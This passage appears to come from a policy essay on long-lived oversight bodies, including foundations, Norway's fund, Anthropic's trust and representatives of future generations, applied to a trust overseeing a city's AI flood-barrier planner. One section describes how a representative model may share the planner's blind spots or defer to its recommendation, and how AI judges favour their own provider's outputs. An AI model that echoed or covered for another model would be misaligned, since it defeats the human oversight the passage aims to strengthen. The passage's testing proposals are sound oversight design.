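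The brewer J. C. Jacobsen created the Carlsberg Foundation, one of the oldest such bodies, in 1876. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects the foundation's board from among the academy's own members, so neither the brewery nor the sitting directors can appoint their friends. The foundation's charter long required it to own at least 51 per cent of the brewing company. In 2007 it got permission to own less as long as it kept a majority of the votes, which let the company raise money for a large takeover without the foundation losing control.

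In 2018, Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, and three co-authors published a comparison of foundation-owned companies with other companies. The foundations kept their companies longer than other owners did, and the companies borrowed less, replaced managers less often and survived longer. In an earlier study of listed companies, Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that foundation ownership was not associated with worse financial performance. This is surprising because the controlling owner of such a company has no personal stake in its profits.

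This evidence is better than any available for AI trusts, but it doesn't come from an experiment. Founders often hand over a company only after it has become secure, and a secure company would probably last longer under any owner. A brewery's survival also doesn't prove that its foundation served the public well.

Danish foundations sometimes use their power over the companies they control. In October 2025, the chair and six other directors of the drug maker Novo Nordisk announced they would leave after a dispute with its controlling foundation. The foundation's chair then took over as chair of the company's board. A trust whose directors never disagree with management may have less influence than its documents suggest. But the Novo dispute also left one person chairing both the foundation and the company it was supposed to oversee.

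### Norway's spending rule

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, whose AI screening of companies appeared among the first cases, relies on ordinary democratic institutions. Parliament sets its legal framework, the finance ministry writes its mandate, and the central bank invests the money. Since 2001, governments have followed a rule to spend, over time, only the fund's expected return after inflation. They estimated that return at 4 per cent a year until 2017 and have used 3 per cent since.

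If the fund really earns 3 per cent and the government spends 3 per cent, its real value stays about the same. If the government spends 4 per cent at the start of each year, the fund shrinks by a factor of

0.96 × 1.03 = 0.989

a year and has lost about 43 per cent of its value after 50 years. A new finance minister, or a voter, can check whether the government is keeping to the rule with one division.

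Norway's spending rule is a political commitment, not a legal limit, and it allows higher spending in bad times. Spending rose above 3 per cent during the pandemic in 2020, then fell. The fund received its first deposit in 1996 and held around 20 trillion kroner by late 2025, more than half of it from investment returns. Norway also had strong public institutions before it had oil, so the rule does not fully explain the fund's success. The Pacific island of Nauru also put its phosphate income into a trust, but lost most of the money through bad investments and overspending.

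Norway's parliament can quickly change the rules of the country's sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 it suspended the exclusion of companies on ethical grounds, partly out of concern that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in large technology companies. The decision has legitimacy because elected politicians made it openly, but a body meant to restrain politicians would need stronger protection from such changes.

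| | Anthropic's trust | Danish industrial foundations | Norway's fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | The trustees, after consulting the company | Often the sitting board; for Carlsberg, a scientific academy | The government appoints the central bank's board |
| Where the money comes from | The company's resources | Profits of the company it owns | Oil revenue and investment returns |
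| Who can change the terms | Trustees with others, or a stockholder supermajority (2023 terms) | The board, with a public authority's consent | Parliament |
| Who enforces them | The company and some large stockholders | The public authority | Parliament and its auditors |

### How lasting bodies fail

Capture occurs when the people under oversight gain influence over the overseers. In August 2026, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left Anthropic's trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees who can hope for a senior job at the company have a motive to be too lenient with it, though one move doesn't show that the trust was. An early sign of capture is a growing share of trustees who come from the company or leave to work for it.

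A body drifts when its members gradually start to serve a different purpose. Changing purpose openly can be healthy. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began in 1938 to fight polio and took up birth defects in 1958, once there was a polio vaccine. Drift is harder to notice because nobody announces it. The first sign may be in the minutes, if members stop citing the founding purpose to explain their decisions.

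A body can also become irrelevant while keeping its formal powers. In November 2023, the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then took him back within five days after almost all the staff threatened to leave. Neglect can also make a body irrelevant. Anthropic's trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats, but one of those four had been vacant since May 2026. In early October, loops counted three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, with the chief executive able to break a tie. Seats that stay empty for months are an early sign of irrelevance, as are years in which the body never sends anything back.

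A trust can drift from its purpose, but it can also be held to its terms too rigidly. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares for the needy and for other charitable work in Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the United States. The shares turned out to be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The foundation in charge asked a court to let it spend some of the money in poorer places nearby, and the court refused in 1986. If trustees keep asking for exceptions, or money piles up unspent, the trust's terms probably no longer fit its circumstances.

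### A trust for the barrier's AI planner

Unlike Anthropic's trust, the river trust would review particular recommendations. Its purpose could be "to ensure that automated advice about the city's flood defences is accurate and open to challenge", which would still apply however many times the model changed. It would not make the trustees representatives of residents not yet born, a job some countries give to a commissioner.

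| | The trust may | The trust may not |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Read the planner's instructions, data, full outputs, rejected options and error reports; run secret tests; question engineers in private | Publish customers' personal details or security weaknesses |
| Stop | Suspend the planner's authority to advise; hold a recommendation for 60 days, and once more for another 60 | Stop maintenance, flood closures or an upgrade that the tides have triggered |
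| Decide | Require a second calculation by engineers who don't use the planner | Choose the barrier |

The city has to write the inspection rights into its contract with the planner's operator, because the city's trust deed cannot bind the operator. The operator should answer requests within ten working days. If it claims that some material is confidential, an independent referee should read it and decide, since otherwise an operator with something to hide would be judging its own claim.

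The limits on stopping exist because delaying the barrier is also risky. A hold of 120 days after the year 11 review would still leave the board time to decide by year 12, but a trust with an unlimited veto could delay the barrier long enough for the city to flood. The board could overrule a hold before it ended, but only by a public vote with written reasons. Suspending the planner is safer because the engineers can work without it, provided they have kept in practice.

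Five trustees could serve five-year terms, with one term ending each year, so that a new river board never faces five new trustees. The tide service, an engineering institution, a university and a randomly selected panel of residents would each choose one trustee, and the river board would choose the fifth. If a seat stayed empty for 90 days, the charity regulator would fill it. A court could remove a trustee for misconduct or long absence, but the river board could not remove one for disagreeing with it. No trustee could own shares in the operator, or work for it within two years of leaving the trust.

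The city should pay for the trust in advance. If the trust needs £500,000 a year in today's prices, a deposit of £25 million would support it at a return of 2 per cent after inflation. The deed should set annual spending at 2 per cent of the fund's value, not at £500,000. If the return turned out to be 1 per cent, fixed spending would empty the fund in about 70 years. Under the percentage rule, the trust would still have about £9 million in year 100, although it could then spend only £180,000 a year.

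Whether the trust is worth £25 million depends on how much it improves the later boards' decisions. On the earlier figures, lowering the chance that the city fails to make a needed upgrade by one percentage point is worth about £4 million today. The trust would therefore have to lower that chance by just over six points to pay for itself through the upgrade alone. There is no evidence that it would. A city with several long-lived projects could spread the cost by using one trust for all of them.

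Because the trust has no beneficiaries, the deed should let the charity regulator, the tide service or any 100 residents ask a court to enforce it. The operator should have no vote on changing or closing the trust, and first board members should keep no special rights after they leave office. Closing the trust would require a two-thirds vote by each of two successive boards and a court's agreement that the purpose no longer needed a separate body. Any money left would go to maintaining the barrier.

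## Giving people not yet born a voice

The river trust checks whether the AI planner's advice is accurate, but it takes no position on who should pay. If the board builds the smaller barrier, today's residents save £200 million, and people in year 20 may face a bill of £600 million. Today's residents can complain about their taxes at a board meeting, but most of the people who will live behind the barrier over the next century have not been born. Several countries have set up offices to speak for such people, and some researchers have proposed giving part of the job to an AI.

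### The argument, premise by premise

1. People affected by a decision should have a say in it.
2. Decisions made today affect people who do not exist yet.
3. Those people cannot speak for themselves.
4. Somebody should therefore speak for them.

The second premise is hard to dispute for a barrier that has to last 100 years. The third is true of the unborn, but it matters less in the near future. Everyone who will be over 20 when the upgrade is due is already alive, though many are too young to vote.

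Most of the disagreement concerns the first premise, which political theorists call the all-affected principle. Taken literally, it would give a vote on the barrier to a village downstream, and perhaps to anyone who trades with the city. Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, also describes a weaker version, in which decision-makers must at least consider the interests of everyone affected. A family court does this for a baby. The weaker version is easier to accept, but it supports only a duty to consider future people, not a right to a representative. The board might claim to have done its duty by setting pure time preference at zero. A representative's job would be to notice when the calculation leaves out a harm.

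### Objections and replies

Voters can remove a member of parliament who misrepresents them, but people living 80 years from now can neither appoint nor dismiss whoever represents them today. Rose borrows an answer from the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld, who defines a representative as anyone the relevant audience, here a parliament or government, accepts as standing in for a group. This explains how an office for future people can function, but the audience could also accept a fraud. Byskov and Hyams propose a stricter test, hypothetical acceptance, under which a representative qualifies only if we could reasonably expect future generations to accept them. They think communities already suffering from climate change best meet this test, because they know something of the conditions later people will face. Living voters can also authorise the office itself. *Institutional Innovations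 for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of six countries that found more than 75 per cent support for such institutions. That support is a reasonable basis for letting somebody argue on behalf of future people, but a weaker one for letting them overrule an elected board.

The representative also doesn't know what future people will want. Averchenkova and colleagues answer that future people will at least need clean air, food and water, and will probably value security and self-determination. Shlomo Shoham, who held the Israeli post, claimed to protect the widest range of future choices instead of any particular interest. For the river city, this aim supports buying land for a later upgrade. It is less helpful in choosing between a higher wall and a wetland, because future residents will disagree about that among themselves, as people do now.

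Derek Parfit, whose argument about time and distance appeared earlier, raised another objection, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. A large construction project changes where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. A child conceived a month later is a different child. By year 90, perhaps nobody in the city would have existed if the board had chosen the other barrier. A family flooded that year can't complain that the smaller barrier made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born.

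Some choices affect who will be born. If the same number of people will live either way, Parfit thought it worse if those who live have worse lives, whoever they are. Others appeal to rights. Someone who buries a bomb under a school, set to explode in 90 years, wrongs the children it kills, even if burying it affected which children were born. A representative can speak for whoever will live with a decision's consequences, just as a fire code protects whoever is in the building.

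The most practical objection is that a representative who wins more money for year 100 may be taking it from people today who need it more. If consumption per head grows by 1.5 per cent a year, the average resident in year 100 will consume 4.4 times as much as one today. With μ at 1.25, the value in the British discount-rate review, an extra pound will matter about a sixth as much to that person as it does to the average resident today. The city can reduce this problem by charging the owners of property behind the barrier instead of adding a flat fee to every water bill. The average also doesn't show that some people in year 100 will be too poor to move away from a flood.

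In a chapter of *The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021), John Bird, who co-founded The Big Issue, a magazine sold by homeless people, describes today's poor as largely the grandchildren whom the planners of Britain's welfare state left behind. On this view, reducing poverty now also protects future generations. But the board will still face some choices between a school meal today and a flood defence for 2120, so it should hear from today's poor as well as from the representative, and give neither automatic priority.

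### Power and survival

Rose searched the world's liberal democracies for staffed public bodies that bring the interests of future generations into government or parliament across many policy areas, and found 25, of which 16 still existed. Independent guardians, such as commissioners, had the most powers on average, but only four of the nine survived. Eight of the ten councils that bring together unions, businesses and campaign groups survived. Only four of the 25 bodies could force politicians to deal with their objections.

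| Body | Strongest power | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's commissioner | Delaying a bill | Worked from 2001 to 2005; nobody refilled the post |
| Hungary's ombudsman | Taking legal action | Worked from 2008 to 2011; a weaker deputy commissioner replaced it |
| Wales's commissioner | Recommendations that public bodies must answer | In office since 2016 |
| Belgium's sustainable development council | The government must give reasons for rejecting its advice | Has worked since 1997 |
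| Finland's Committee for the Future | Reports and debate | Has worked since 1993 |

Israel's commissioner could examine any bill and was the only one of the 25 bodies with access to the stage when politicians adopt policy. Members of parliament came to resent the interference, and the post stayed empty for years before parliament repealed the law that established it. Hungary's ombudsman could investigate complaints and go to court. The constitution protected the office, but a government with a two-thirds majority wrote a new one, and the deputy who took over in 2012 needs a superior's help to reach the government.

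Finland's committee consists of sitting members of parliament. It debates the government's report on the future, studies new technology and discusses scenarios 20 to 50 years ahead. It can't block anything, so other politicians have little reason to abolish it.

These cases suggest that strong powers make an office a target, but 25 bodies are too few to prove it. France's council for future generations had little power but lasted only three years. Belgium's council has kept a real power for decades, perhaps because ministers can always comply by explaining themselves.

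Wales has gone furthest in making future generations part of everyday administration. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to set well-being objectives, take reasonable steps to meet them and consider long-term effects. The Future Generations Commissioner advises these bodies and can review how they make decisions, but cannot cancel a decision. A body must follow the recommendations from a review unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to address the issue, and it must publish its response.

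The best-known case is the M4 relief road, a £1.6 billion motorway planned around Newport. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed it at a public inquiry. The inspector recommended building it, but the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it in June 2019. Drakeford treated the cost and the damage to nearby wetlands as separate grounds, either of which would have stopped the road, so it is hard to tell how much Howe's objection contributed.

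In 2025, ten years after the Act, the Auditor General for Wales reported that it had influenced public bodies but had not produced the intended system-wide change. Bird, who wants a similar law for the whole UK, had already acknowledged in 2021 that the Welsh law was having difficulty changing how people think.

### The UN declaration

On 22 September 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations. In *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo say national and regional efforts have gained momentum since then. But many of their examples, including the Finnish committee and the Welsh Act, are older than the declaration. They also list a UN special envoy for future generations, but the declaration only notes a proposal to appoint one.

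The European Union has since launched a strategy for intergenerational fairness. The UN deserves little credit for it, because the European Commission's president had promised a commissioner for the subject two months before the vote. The declaration commits the General Assembly to review progress in its session starting in September 2028. For now, the declaration is mainly a statement of intent that campaigners can quote to their own governments.

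### John and MacAskill's four reforms

The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill propose a wider programme in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, another chapter of *The Long View*. They sort the causes of short-term politics into lack of knowledge, lack of motivation, and institutions that reward quick results. Three of their four proposals leave existing legislatures in charge.

- Research institutes inside government would report on long-term trends and on the likely effects of policies, and would set their own agenda. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment that produced about 750 studies from 1972, but Congress closed it in 1995, so even a purely advisory body can be short-lived.
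- Futures assemblies would consist of 50 to 250 randomly selected citizens, serving for about two years on a legislator's salary. Their advice would not bind anyone, but a government that ignored it would risk its reputation.
- Posterity impact assessments would accompany any bill with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. In a strict version, legislators would have to pay an insurance premium against the expected damage.

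The fourth proposal is to create a second chamber devoted to future generations, and every law would need the chamber's consent. Its members would be citizens and experts chosen by lot. Decades later, their successors would judge how well their decisions had turned out and set their pensions accordingly. Each group of members would therefore have a reason to please the next, which would in turn want to please the one after that.

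John and MacAskill call this chamber speculative and expect it to take decades or longer. They cite Hungary and Israel as evidence that strong bodies are still too partisan to survive a change of government. Like the chain of forecasters described earlier, the pensions could also fail if several chambers in a row rewarded the same mistake. Members would need to be young enough to collect their pensions, which suggests an age limit that would make the chamber less representative.

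### Speaking as a later generation

Future Design, a research programme from Japan, asks living people to play the part of future ones. SOIF's *The Promise of Future Design* calls these imaginary future persons the crux of the method. In 2017 Yoshio Kamijo, Tatsuyoshi Saijo and two colleagues published a laboratory test in which each "generation" was a group of three people choosing between two sums to share. Option A paid about $36 and option B about $27. Choosing A reduced both options by $9 for the next group, while choosing B left them unchanged.

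Four generations that all choose A get $36 + $27 + $18 + $9 = $90 in total. If they all choose B, they get 4 × $27 = $108, but the first generation has to give up $9 for strangers.

Among ordinary groups, 28 per cent chose B. When the researchers asked one of the three members to speak for later generations, 60 per cent did. That is a large effect for such a simple change, though the sums were small and the discussions short. A board member who has to defend a tax rise to angry neighbours may find it harder to keep speaking for later generations.

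Starting in 2015, the town of Yahaba in northern Japan tried the method on real plans. Some residents argued as themselves and others as people living in 2060. After months of conversation, the two sides debated subjects such as infrastructure and healthcare, according to a feature in the Miami Herald. They then had to agree on a joint list of measures, and more than half came from the "future" side. In 2018 the mayor declared Yahaba a Future Design town, and officials later used the method for the town's general plan.

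Residents also accepted a 6 per cent rise in water charges to renew ageing pipes. Earlier workshops on the water system had made them more willing to do so, so the result wasn't due to Future Design alone. Yahaba shows that the method can influence a town's official plans. Without a comparison to a similar town that planned in the usual way, nobody knows whether those plans are better for the people of 2060.

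### How to build an AI voice

An AI could play the role of a future resident at every meeting without fatigue or social pressure from neighbours. *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?* (Scheuermann and Aristidou, 2024) sorts the possible roles by whether the AI may speak and whether it may decide. A facilitator does neither and might only reserve time on the agenda for absent people. A consultant speaks, an optimiser decides how to allocate resources without joining the discussion, and a collaborator speaks and votes. The paper proposes these roles but does not test them.

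To build such a voice for the river city, staff would choose a scenario for year 60, including the sea level, the population and the city's wealth. They would describe some residents, give a language model the scenario and the planner's proposal, and ask what those residents would object to. An engineer would then check the factual claims. Every step depends on somebody's assumptions, and the choice of scenario probably matters most. A model given a description of a rich city will produce different objections from one given a description of a poor city.

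*The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) tested a similar idea with absent people who are alive now. An AI tool transcribed a discussion among 19 students about making a campus greener, invented three people whom the students had overlooked, including a local business owner worried about costs, and wrote objections for them. Groups later asked an expert panel about small businesses. The students rated the tool highly for starting new discussions but less highly for the questions it wrote, which some found too general. One student warned that it could become a poor substitute for inviting the missing people. That danger is smaller for people not yet born, since nobody can invite them, but the city could still use the AI as an excuse not to ask its teenagers.

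At a European Commission workshop, participants talked to four AI characters from 2040, whom the organisers had based on early signs of social and technological change. EU Policy Lab's *Many futures, many voices* (2026) reports that some of the answers felt too specific and left little room for other views of the future. A fluent answer can hide how little anyone knows about 2040. Unexplained objects from the characters' backpacks, such as a "sensory limitation visor", led to richer conversations.

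*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment, which tested persuasion by giving 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter from 2050, signed by a stranger or by the parent's own child. The letters increased empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations to charity. The analysis included only people who had read both a hopeful and a gloomy version. This left 659 people in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the two letter groups, so the groups may not have been fully comparable. Even so, the experiment gives a board little reason to expect that a moving letter would change its vote.

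### Whose assumptions the voice carries

In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), Fulay, Zhu and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-4o, to vote on behalf of 100 invented Americans. As a delegate, the model predicted how each person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good each result would be for that person in the short and long term. On contested issues, giving more weight to the long term moved the votes towards the model's default opinion. GPT-4o's agreement with its default rose from 63 to 83 per cent. Average support across the models for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent.

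On subjects where experts broadly agree, such as vaccination, the same change moved votes towards the experts' view. An AI trustee may therefore be useful for reminding a board of settled science. It is less trustworthy on whether people in year 60 will prefer a wall or a wetland, because the preferences it attributes to them may come from its developer's training.

Newer models have a related weakness. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) compared six models playing Korean citizens with national surveys and found average gaps of 23 to 31 percentage points. In 110 comparisons between social groups using the main model, GPT-6-sol, the simulated groups differed in the same direction as the real ones 49 times and in the opposite direction 51 times. The simulated citizens also changed their minds about as much when they couldn't see each other's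 arguments as when they could. Jang and colleagues conclude that such simulations are better suited to raising arguments than to standing in for a public.

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) treats human endorsement as the most solid basis for judging whether an AI represents somebody well. People not yet born cannot endorse anything, nor have they answered surveys, as Koreans have. Models also carry the norms of the period their training text comes from, a problem that *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) calls "value lock-in". An AI speaking for the people of 2086 may therefore express the opinions of 2026. Researchers could measure this by training a model only on text from before 1966, asking it to speak for the people of 2026, and comparing its answers with current surveys.

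The city can reduce the problem by asking for several simulated future residents who disagree with one another. It should publish the scenario and instructions used to create each one, and treat their objections as questions to investigate rather than as votes.

### When the planner and the representative are similar models

Suppose the AI planner misses a flaw in the smaller barrier, and the city uses a similar model to represent future residents. The second model may miss the same flaw, and the board would then take the lack of an objection as the consent of people not yet born.

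The size of this risk depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. If each has a 20 per cent chance of missing the flaw and their errors are independent, both will miss it 4 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation ρ, the chance becomes

0.20² + ρ × 0.20 × 0.80.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which made them equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, both models miss the flaw 7 per cent of the time. At 0.8, the figure rises to 17 per cent, so the second model adds almost no protection. Closely related models may well have a correlation nearer 0.8. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that AI judges tend to overrate weaker models, especially those from their own provider, because they mark a wrong answer as right when they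 would have given it themselves.

Shared values are a problem even if neither model makes a factual error. If both favour large construction projects, the planner will recommend the full barrier and the representative will report that future people want it. The supplier may also prefer a representative that rarely criticises its planner.

The representative's model should therefore come from a different developer, under a contract that the planner's operator does not control. The board can test the representative by presenting the same two barriers twice and changing only which one the planner is said to have recommended. If the representative's preference changes with the recommendation, it is following the planner. An AI that will be retired in two years cannot answer for which objections are put to the board, so a named person should choose them and be accountable for that choice.

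### Advice, delay or veto

A representative can do the most before the planner starts work, when adding an option is still easy. For the river barrier, the representative might ask the planner to cost an option in which the board builds the smaller barrier and puts the £200 million it saves into a reserve. At a real return of 3 per cent, the reserve would hold £361 million in year 20, or about 60 per cent of the cost of the upgrade. Later residents would then share in the saving as well as the risk, though today's residents would give up the £200 million.

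The representative should comment again on the draft recommendation before board members commit themselves in public, and then at each review of the tide readings. The city then has to decide what happens if the board disagrees with the representative.

| Power | Existing or proposed example | Benefit for the barrier | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, with a duty to reply | Belgium's council | The board has to put its reasons on record | The board can reply with a form letter |
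| Delay | Israel's commissioner | There is time for a second calculation | Repeated delays could make the upgrade late |
| Veto | John and MacAskill's second chamber | The board cannot ignore future residents | One mistaken refusal could leave the city unprotected |

A veto suits decisions for which doing nothing is safe, such as whether to build on the last wetland. The barrier is different, because blocking an upgrade the city needs would cost it £2,400 million more than it saved. The representative also knows no more about the sea than the board does, and has no mandate from the people who would be flooded.

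The best combination seems to be advice with a duty to reply, plus one short delay. The river trust can already hold a recommendation for up to 120 days. If the representative had a separate 120 days, the board would have only about four months left between the year 11 review and its deadline in year 12, so the two delays should run at the same time.

The city could also give the representative one stronger power, which would apply only to decisions to remove protection. If the representative objects to cancelling an upgrade that the tides have triggered, the board would need a two-thirds vote to cancel it.
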